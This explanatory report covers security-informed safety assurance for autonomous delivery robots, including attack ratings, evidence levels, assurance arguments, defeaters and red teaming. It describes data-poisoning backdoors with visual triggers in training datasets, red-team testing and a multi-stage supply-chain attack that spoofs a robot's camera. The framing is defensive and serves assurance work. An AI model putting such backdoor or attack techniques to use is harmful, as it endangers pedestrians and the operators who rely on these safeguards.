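Next, the team looks for easier paths. An attack path *P′* dominates another path *P* if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder in any of the five factors:

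C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) for every factor

*C* is the set of damage scenarios that a path can cause, and *v* gives the levels of time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that the path needs. For instance, if an open debug port exposes a key, an attacker doesn't have to extract the key by measuring the chip's power use. Testing the power measurements in a laboratory would waste money until the company has closed the port. After that, measuring the power might be the easiest remaining path, so the team has to examine it again.

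A team can leave an attack unrated if an easier attack that nobody can prevent has the same consequences. For example, anyone can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it, so the team can drop an attack that causes a chip fault if the fault only stops the robot in the same way, and record why. A fault that stops the whole fleet, or makes one robot ignore pedestrians, has different consequences and still needs a rating.

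### Evidence before credit

For the remaining paths, the proposal sets three levels of evidence for the claim that the hardware resists the attack:

- Argued. The team writes down why it needs no special evidence and which assumption would reopen the question.
- Documented. The supplier or an outside laboratory provides a summary of an evaluation that covers this particular protection in the configuration used.
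- Demonstrated. The team can review test results for hardware and software equivalent to the finished product.

The required level depends on how bad the damage is and how far it extends:

| Impact | Effect limited to one vehicle | Effect on other vehicles, or on a check that other protections depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Argued | Argued |
| Moderate | Argued | Documented |
| Major or severe | Documented | Demonstrated |

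The level rises from "documented" to "demonstrated" if somebody has already published an attack on the same family of components. Breier and Hou accept documented evidence for a severe impact limited to one vehicle because the attacker must have had physical access to that vehicle. This reasoning is less convincing for a robot parked on a pavement, where a stranger can reach it and the person it hits may have nothing to do with the attack. The proposal allows organisations to raise the level, and a delivery company would have good reason to require a demonstration.

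Until the team has the required evidence, it rates the attack as if the chip had no resistance to it. It assumes that the attacker is repeating a method that already works and has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage. A description of the chip's protections does not count as evidence. Breier and Hou describe a protection that could detect a single flipped bit but did not work against a laser, which typically flips several neighbouring bits.

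They tried the method on an invented but representative gateway, a computer that passes messages between parts of a car. Seven of the eight attack paths they considered required physical access. The two cruder methods gave all seven a risk of 1 or 2, including the path through an open debug port to a secret that every car of that type shared. With the new rules, four of the eight paths had a risk of 4 and one had a risk of 5. They could drop two other paths, with the assumptions for doing so recorded.

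The rating of the last path, an attempt to extract the keys that authenticate messages inside the car, depended heavily on evidence from the supplier. With a suitable evaluation summary, the total was 27 and the risk 2, compared with a total of 8 and a risk of 5 without one.

Redesigning a system can be better than testing it, as the shared secret illustrates. Proving that the gateway protected the secret would have required two evaluations. The proposed redesign uses digital certificates instead, so the car holds only a public key and there is no shared secret to steal.

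The no-credit rule gives the supplier a reason to test the chip and stops an analyst's guess from lowering the risk rating. It does not make the ratings more accurate as forecasts, since an untested chip may be very hard to attack. The rule could be expensive for a small robot maker that buys standard chips and can't persuade the supplier to share test results. Such a company may find it cheaper to change the design so that a successful attack affects only one robot.

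### A review of ten published attacks

Breier and Hou also examined ten successful attacks on car components or communication protocols, published between 2008 and 2025. In all of them, the researchers had physical possession of the hardware, as an owner or a laboratory analyst would.

Seven of the ten attacks used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. Two of these read the software through an accessible port, and five used a fault to defeat a security check. In one case, researchers extracted all of an instrument cluster's software in about three days with roughly 300,000 voltage disturbances. Four studies included an attack on a cryptographic calculation, and one of those also attacked a security check. The sample is too selective to show how common each kind of attack is, but it supports checking debug ports before paying for a cryptographic evaluation.

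Eight attacks could affect other vehicles or defeated a check that other protections depended on. In the 2008 study, researchers who had extracted a manufacturer's key could copy a remote control after intercepting just two of its messages. Physical access to one component therefore allowed remote attacks on other cars. A rating based only on the first step would not reflect this.

The two cruder methods would rate all ten attacks very low. If the impact of each was at least major, the new rules would require demonstrated evidence for eight and documented evidence for two, so they would not have missed any. This test is fairly easy to pass because the sample contains no failed attacks. Requiring laboratory tests for every chip would have done just as well. Breier and Hou acknowledge that the review cannot show whether their method requires too much evidence, and that they have not measured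 whether different analysts would reach the same ratings.

### Can these ratings handle poisoned data?

The proposal covers attacks on genuine hardware but not sensor spoofing or supply-chain tampering. Poisoning is harder to rate because the attacker may add the bad data years before anyone is harmed, and the five factors leave unclear which of these moments the rating should apply to.

Suppose somebody adds images with a trigger to a public dataset, and a robot trained on them encounters the trigger two years later. A plausible rating for the work itself is one week (1 point), proficient skill (3), public knowledge (0), unlimited access to the dataset (0) and standard equipment (0). The total is 4, which means high feasibility. But the standard counts the time needed to develop and apply an attack, so an analyst might include the two-year wait. Elapsed time would then score 19, and the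 total would be 22, which means low feasibility. If the analyst also considered access to the robot instead of the dataset, they could rate the window of opportunity as difficult, which would raise the total to 32, or very low feasibility.

Waiting takes the attacker almost no work, so it should not count as effort. The company can avoid this confusion by rating adding the data and showing the trigger separately, since each step may need a different person, place and time. For instance, a labelling contractor may have had access to the data for one month in 2024, while anyone on the street can show the trigger today by holding up a sign.

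Even then, the method rates only future attacks. If the company restricts access to its dataset in 2026, new poisoning becomes less feasible, but any poisoned images added in 2024 are still there. The company needs to assess the older data separately, based on who could change it at the time. It can't use a low rating for future attacks as evidence that the existing model is clean.

A single total also hides differences between poisoning attacks. An attacker who controls the training, as in the blue-cup experiment, needs fewer poisoned examples than a stranger who can only add data. Breier and Hou cite a study of driving models that concluded an attacker's effort cannot be expressed as one value. The company would learn more from a measured limit on how many examples each contributor could add than from a single total.

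Parts of the hardware proposal would also apply to training data. The attacker profiles could include a labeller, a stranger who stages scenes for the cameras, a supplier of pretrained models and an employee who approves data. Since one dataset can affect every robot, the company would need demonstrated evidence whenever the possible damage was major or severe. Without it, the company would have to assume that each contributor could plant a backdoor. But this evidence is more limited than it is for a chip. A laboratory can attack a production chip and measure how often it fails, while poisoning a copy of a dataset does not show whether the original is clean.

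New research can also change the rating of an old dataset. After the experiments by Souly and colleagues, for example, a dataset no longer looked safe just because it was large. A company can reassess an old model only if it still knows what data it was trained on. UNECE requires the approval documents for a vehicle type to remain available for at least ten years after production ends, but these need not include the training data or its history. If someone discovers in 2034 that a public dataset was poisoned in 2026, a company that kept records of its training data can find out which of its robots were trained on that dataset.

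## How is an assurance argument built to include adversaries?

Ratings help a company decide which attacks to defend against first. The company then has to show that these defenses have made its robots safe enough to use. Most companies will start from a safety case that covers only accidents.

### What changes in an existing safety case

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, went through such a case claim by claim. It was a simplified case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The hazards stayed the same once attacks counted as causes, because a pump can give an overdose whether a worn part or an intruder is responsible. But the case could no longer treat those hazards as bad luck, and most of its claims needed more support:

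| Claim in the safety case | What changes when attacks count as causes |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service safely | The case states who might attack and with what resources. New claims cover secrets and the use of the device to attack other systems |
| It will stay safe in future | The case covers malicious events as well as failures, and protections that weaken as attackers improve |
| Staff have set it up correctly and know how to use it | The wording stays the same, but the evidence includes independent checks, restricted access to settings and security training |
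| The delivered device matches the one that testers evaluated | The wording stays the same, but the claim matters much more because somebody could tamper with the device on the way |
| Known weaknesses can't cause harm | The case also covers development tools that could insert malicious code or deliberately hide a finding |

Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant part of a safety case has to deal with security explicitly. They analysed only the outline of one case, so their result can't show how much work a real one would take. They also matched claims to a US government catalogue of protective measures. The claim about correct set-up matched ten entries, such as giving each account only the rights it needs. Such a list can reveal a missing measure, but it is not evidence that the measures work on a particular device.

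The hazard analysis behind the case also has to include attacks. In their 2020 golf-cart project, Bloomfield and colleagues focused on the data connections of the vehicle's machine-learning components and asked what would happen if data failed to arrive or had the wrong value. If a camera image was missing, a safety engineer would think of a broken camera and a security engineer of someone tampering with the lens, but both lead to an unwanted emergency stop. The team recommended checking that the camera is sending images of good enough quality, which helps in both cases. They assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it.

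### One argument or two?

A company can write one joint argument for safety and security, two arguments with explicit links, or a safety argument that assumes the system is secure.

The best reason for a joint argument is that decisions about safety and security affect each other. A password on the robots' remote stop command keeps out pranksters but delays the operator by seconds in an emergency, and only somebody who considers both effects can choose well. Netkachova and Bloomfield add a commercial reason in *Security Informed Safety*. Customers don't want to pay for assurance twice, or to find out late in a project that the safety and security requirements conflict and the system needs a redesign. However, the people who maintain a joint argument have to understand both subjects, and they may have to reopen it after each new attack.

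Linked but separate safety and security arguments suit a company in which different specialists do the work and different people may read the results. The delivery company could show its safety argument to the city and keep the details of its defences confidential. Mohamad suggests a similar approach for suppliers with secrets to protect, who could describe what part of their case contains without revealing the details. This design depends on the links between the two arguments. If the safety argument assumes that only the company can change the braking software, the security argument needs a claim in the same words, and its owner has to warn the safety team if that claim weakens. Otherwise each team may believe that the other has dealt with the problem.

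A safety argument that assumes security is the shortest and the easiest to check. It can be reasonable for a brief trial, such as three robots working offline in a fenced yard for two weeks with staff beside them. An openly stated assumption is also more honest than a claim with weak evidence. But Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that the supposed gap between a safety system and the outside world is often a myth. On a public pavement, the assumption would cover everything anyone might deliberately do to a robot.

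For the delivery fleet, a joint argument is best wherever an attack could injure someone, because most of the serious attacks combine a security failure with a physical hazard. A separate security argument can cover the theft of customers' addresses. The joint argument can refer to confidential test reports without reproducing them.

### What AMLAS covers

The joint argument needs a part about the pedestrian model. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, provides much of it in six stages:

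1. Scoping: decide which of the robot's safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable limits on the model's output.
3. Data: state what the data must contain, then collect and check it.
4. Learning: train several models and choose one.
5. Verification: test the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: install the model in the robot and test the two together in realistic situations.

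Each stage has a template for the matching part of the argument. The templates also mark the questions they leave open, such as whether the robot's safety requirements are correct.

Version 1, from February 2021, covers attackers only lightly. It counts a security requirement only if it affects how dangerous the model's output could be, and it mentions adversarial behaviour only as a possible source of wrong inputs after deployment. Developers check their data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, but a poisoned dataset can pass all four checks. For example, every label was accurate in the clean-label attack on the racing game. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate completeness with 43 kinds of road sign under varying weather, time of day and obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A developer who collected examples of every combination could still miss a backdoor triggered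 by a yellow square on the sign, because the square is not one of the listed conditions.

They also suggest monitoring whether the robot's camera images resemble the training data. This could detect unfamiliar weather but may miss a planted trigger, because the training data contains examples of the trigger.

AMLAS therefore leaves the rest of the argument to cover who could have changed the data, whether the chip resists deliberate faults, and what connected systems can do to the robot. The delivery company could keep the six stages and add a fifth check on the data, that no outsider contributed more than a set number of examples.

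### How an attack paper becomes a defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them. In an example from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), the claim is that a small drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

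A published attack can become a defeater in the same form. Suppose the delivery company claims that its robots run the approved model correctly, because the digital fingerprint of the weights matches. In April 2026 researchers ruined several models by changing one instruction in a mathematics library, without touching the weights. The company can deal with this result in five steps:

1. Find the part of the argument that the result affects. The fingerprint is still correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the model's output is right.
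2. Write the doubt as an exception: "unless somebody has changed the code that does the calculations".
3. List what the attackers needed. The researchers ran their own program on the same graphics processor, with error correction off.
4. Compare this with the robot. If a supplier's navigation add-on runs on that processor, the doubt applies. If only the company's software runs there, the doubt doesn't apply yet, but the absence of outside programs becomes an assumption that somebody has to watch.
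5. Respond. The company can extend the fingerprint to the code, remove the add-on, weaken the claim, or accept the risk and record who accepted it.

Some alarming demonstrations should be rejected at the fourth step. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that an Android phone could hijack an airliner. Netkachova and Bloomfield write that a detailed analysis would show the simulated conditions to be unrealistic, and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems. They don't include that analysis, but a company that rejects a defeater should be able to produce its own.

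Even a mathematical proof can have defeaters. Some researchers prove that a model gives the same answer for every image *y* that is close enough to a particular image *x*:

f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ η

Here *η* is the largest change that the proof allows. Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) judged such proofs to be weak evidence. Nobody can list all the images that a camera will take, the choice of *η* is arbitrary, and an attacker can cover a stop sign. Such a proof supports a claim about the images tested, but a claim about performance on the street needs separate evidence.

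### What studies of practice have found

Gohar and colleagues searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for defeaters in published safety arguments and found usable material for only six arguments in ten papers, even after adding their own work on drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven groups: logical fallacies, changed operating conditions, weak evidence, faulty requirements, weak system structure, attacks and uncertainty.

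Their list contains 18 kinds of fallacy but only one kind of attack, "malicious intent", illustrated by someone jamming a drone's radio link. The researchers took the fallacies from an earlier classification and deliberately left detailed lists of attacks to other work, so the single entry doesn't mean that attacks are rare. An evaluator can use the seven groups as a checklist, but needs a much longer list under attacks. The evaluator also needs to review the other groups with attackers in mind, because an attacker can cause a wrong setting or a misleading test result.

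Mohamad studied how companies use security assurance cases, which argue that a product is secure. Twelve employees of a car maker proposed uses for these cases, and he reduced the list to 13. Ten security experts then chose the most valuable, including proving compliance to authorities, deciding whether a product is ready for production, and defending the company in court. These uses can conflict, because an engineer who wants to find weaknesses will write down every doubt, while a lawyer may prefer that the company had never recorded them.

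Mohamad's review of 51 studies found many methods for writing an assurance case but little about checking its quality or keeping it up to date. The researchers who proposed a method usually also wrote and judged the examples. Most of these studies predate the car industry's current cybersecurity standard, so practice may have improved since. In focus groups at six companies, he found that individual teams handled security evidence without a plan for the whole organisation, and the main difficulties were organisational rather than technical. If the team that tests chips and the team that signs updates keep separate records, nobody may notice when one team's result undermines the other's claim.

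Research vehicles were no further ahead. The golf-cart team tried PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles, and found that the cart's developers had done only preliminary work on security. The team expected industry to find the code challenging too.

### An argument for the delivery fleet

Suppose the delivery company has 1,000 robots in 20 groups of 50, each with its own server. An update needs two keys, held by different people, and is sent to one group a day. Every robot has a monitor on a separate small computer with its own power supply, distance sensor and connection to the brakes. Staff can change the monitor's rules only by opening the casing. The robots travel at up to 1.5 metres per second, and their routes do not cross roads.

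The top claim is that "on approved routes in daylight, no listed adversary can make a robot with an intact casing drive into a person or onto a road, and no single attack can stop or misdirect more than 50 robots." According to Dstl, statements about what a system should never do are particularly useful because testers can try to produce a counterexample.

The list of adversaries includes passers-by, people who contribute data, software suppliers, criminals on the internet, thieves who take one robot apart to learn how to attack the others, and a dishonest employee acting alone. It excludes two employees who collude and a state that can alter chips in the factory. The company has to publish these exclusions with the claim, since readers might otherwise think the claim covers every adversary.

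Five claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: no outsider can plant a working backdoor in the pedestrian model | Records limit each outsider to 20 images, and 200 poisoned images had no measurable effect on copies of the model | One person stages the same scene for many robots, so the images seem to have separate origins | No attacker has a trigger that works with far fewer images than the tested ones |
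| Hardware: a fault in the main computer can't disable the monitor | Specialists attacked the production boards, and engineers checked that the two computers share no power supply | A strong electromagnetic pulse disturbs both computers at once | The specialists' methods were as good as an attacker's |
| Inputs: no sign, sound or object can make the robot hit a person | Street tests with stripes, tape, false instructions and objects designed to fool both sensors | A person whom both the camera and the monitor's sensor miss, for example because of dark clothing | The monitor's sensor detects people in all permitted weather and light |
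| Connected systems: no account, key, server or robot gives control of more than 50 robots | Testers took over each of them in turn in a test fleet | All the robots run the same software, so one unknown flaw could open every group | No attacker knows of such a flaw |
| Across layers: even if an attacker controls the main computer, the monitor stops the robot before it reaches a person or the road | Trials on a closed track in which testers controlled the main computer | The attacker steers to a place where the monitor's sensors work badly, such as a lowered kerb | Every kerb on the routes is high enough for the monitor to detect |

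The figures are invented, so the company would have to replace them with measurements. It can answer the defeater in the first row by counting images by place and scene instead of by robot. A backdoor scan that finds nothing would add a little support, mainly against well-known kinds of backdoor.

The fourth row is the weakest because the company has no evidence for the assumption in it, and an attacker who knew of a flaw in the common software could strike all 20 groups in the same minute. The company should therefore narrow the second half of the top claim to attacks that use a single stolen account, key or server. It then has to record a fleet-wide stop as an accepted risk and have a plan for clearing 1,000 robots off the pavements.

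When a claim is split into parts, the parts may also fail to cover the whole claim. Mohamad's own method, CASCADE, adds a claim at every split that the parts are complete. Here, that claim would be that all attacks come through data, hardware, inputs, connected systems or some combination of them. Somebody who pushes a robot into the road by hand uses none of these. Only the word "drive" in the top claim excludes this case, so the company should deal with pushing separately.

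### A path through three layers

An attack can succeed even when the first four claims all hold. Suppose criminals break into the company that supplies the navigation add-on and hide malicious code in the next version. Both keyholders approve the update because they find nothing wrong with it, and the add-on has no permission to steer. On the robot, the code flips bits in memory and takes control of the main computer, but the monitor keeps working. The code then replaces the camera images with a recording of an empty pavement and turns the robot towards the road.

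At this point, the training data is clean, the monitor is undamaged, nobody has put anything misleading in the street, and the add-on's official permissions haven't changed. Nobody is in the robot's path, so a monitor that brakes only for obstacles would let the robot roll off the kerb.

Testing the fifth claim reveals this path because the tests start with an attacker who already controls the main computer, so the testers don't need to know how the attacker gained control. They would soon try to drive the robot off the pavement, and the company would learn that the monitor also needs a sensor to detect the pavement's edge.

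That sensor is not enough by itself. If the robot needs two metres to stop at full speed, it can't stop in time when it turns sharply towards the road from one metre away. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at half speed the robot needs only about half a metre. So the monitor also has to limit the speed near the kerb. This monitor is an example of a safety control built from technology without AI, which Dstl recommends where a company can't make a convincing argument for the AI itself.

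### What a red team can show

A red team is a group that deliberately tries to break a system, and Dstl wants red teaming to be an integral part of testing. A successful red team proves that an attack is possible under the conditions of the test. Developers then have to fix the general weakness, not only the examples they received. Hawkins and colleagues hide verification data from developers because a model can learn to handle individual examples without becoming more robust. For the same reason, a red team that has reported ten images that fool a robot should retest it with new ones.

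A failed red-team attack proves much less than a successful one. The list by Gohar and colleagues includes "arguing from ignorance", which means treating a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. Their example is calling a battery healthy because it has never had a fault. A claim that the robots are secure because a red team failed to break them has the same weakness, unless the company can also show that the team would probably have found a serious flaw.

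The company can estimate this by hiding known flaws in a copy of the system. Suppose the team finds 8 of 10 hidden flaws but no unknown ones. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and the team would find it 80% of the time, then:

chance of a flaw after the test = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

But with only ten hidden flaws, the team's true success rate could be as low as 44%, which would leave a 36% chance. Flaws the company knows how to hide are probably also easier to find than those it has never thought of.

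The argument should therefore state what the team did, for example "Four specialists with the source code and two robots tried for six weeks to drive a robot off the kerb and failed." A statement such as "The robots passed a security test" is not useful evidence, because it could also describe an afternoon's work by people without access to the design.

### How an argument expires

Dstl stresses that assurance is "not a one-time thing", because environments, systems and algorithms change. An argument about attackers can also become outdated even if the system and its environment stay the same. For example, researchers defeated error-correcting memory about a year after the advice to rely on it.

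The golf-cart team recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after an update to a safety-related component, and whenever new information about threats appears. For this to happen, each assumption needs an owner who knows what to look for:

| Assumption | What would overturn it | Who must react, and how |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger works with far fewer images | A new poisoning experiment on a similar model | The head of data repeats the test before the next retraining |
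| The hardware tests match attackers' methods | A published attack on the same family of chips | The hardware lead withdraws the claim within a week and orders a new test |
| The monitor's sensor detects people in permitted conditions | A near miss, or a success by the red team | The safety lead suspends operation in those conditions the same day |
| No attacker knows of a flaw in every group | A security warning about any software that the robots use | The security lead disconnects the affected function until there is a fix |
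| The monitor can detect every kerb | Roadworks, or a kerb that the city lowers for wheelchairs | The route manager removes the street before the next delivery |

If each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five last is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one fails within two years is about 65%, so the company should plan and budget for revisions from the start.

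A deadline also needs a default action in case nobody meets it. If a new attack appears while the hardware lead is on holiday, and nobody has checked the claim against it within a week, the robots should switch to a lower speed. Bloomfield and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that equipment may have a shorter useful life as attackers improve. Operators may have to retire a robot whose monitor can't be improved, even if its motors still work.

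Attackers can also target the plan for reacting. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield, the attackers who cut off electricity to 80,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 also blocked telephone systems. If the delivery company's staff can stop the fleet only through the server that is under attack, they have no independent way to react.

### When safety and security conflict

Safety and security engineers conflict most often over urgent security patches. Safety engineers want to test every change before it is deployed, and Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes. Security engineers want to fix a known flaw before attackers exploit it. If full testing takes three weeks and attackers can exploit the flaw tomorrow, the company will lack the evidence it needs whether it releases the patch immediately or waits.

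Repeating old tests after a patch may not quickly show what effect the patch had. In the golf-cart project's simulator, timing varied between runs, so the same test did not always run the same way. When a result changes after a patch, engineers using such a simulator can't tell whether the patch or the simulator caused the change.

The company can prepare for this when it designs the argument. The evidence for the fifth claim doesn't depend on the software in the main computer, so a patch to the Bluetooth program leaves most of that evidence valid. The company could repeat a short set of monitor tests, patch one group of 50 robots, and finish the remaining tests while the other groups work with Bluetooth switched off. A patch to the monitor itself should wait for the full tests, with the robots off the street if necessary.

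Other conflicts come from the response to failure. Attackers can exploit a design that stops whenever something goes wrong, so Netkachova and Bloomfield conclude that trains and power plants built this way also need a way to recover. Access controls can also be dangerous. A robot that ignores everyone without a password is hard to hijack, but a firefighter may need to move it away from a door. The company could allow anyone to release the wheels and push the robot, but allow only staff to drive it.

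The golf-cart team's procedure has a separate step for such conflicts. The two groups of specialists resolve each one, show that the compromise is satisfactory and record the decision. Without that record, a later engineer may see an unlocked wheel release as an oversight and lock it.

### How much assurance is enough?

British safety cases often aim to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which further measures would cost far too much for what they achieve. For accidents, a company can at least try to calculate this. Suppose a better sensor costs £100,000 over five years and prevents an injury that the company values at £2 million. On a simple comparison of costs, the sensor is worth buying if it prevents more than one such injury every 100 years. But nobody knows whether, without the sensor, attacks would cause such an injury once in 10,000 years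 or once a month. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expected in 2013 that companies would struggle to show they had reduced security risks far enough.

Dstl left open the question of how much assurance is enough. It is hard to settle because autonomous systems have no agreed good practice to measure an argument against, so each company has to make its own case. The amount of use gives some guidance. Three robots on a two-week trial accumulate 6 robot-weeks, while 1,000 robots in service for five years accumulate 260,000. The larger fleet is also a more attractive target.

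The delivery company could decide in advance what would make it delay or stop deployment, and keep testing as long as a realistic result could still change its decision to deploy. For example, it might start with one group of 50 robots and add the second only when the red team has failed under stated conditions, every defeater has an answer, and a named manager has signed for each remaining risk. This rule prevents the company from lowering its standard after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that the evidence is sufficient.
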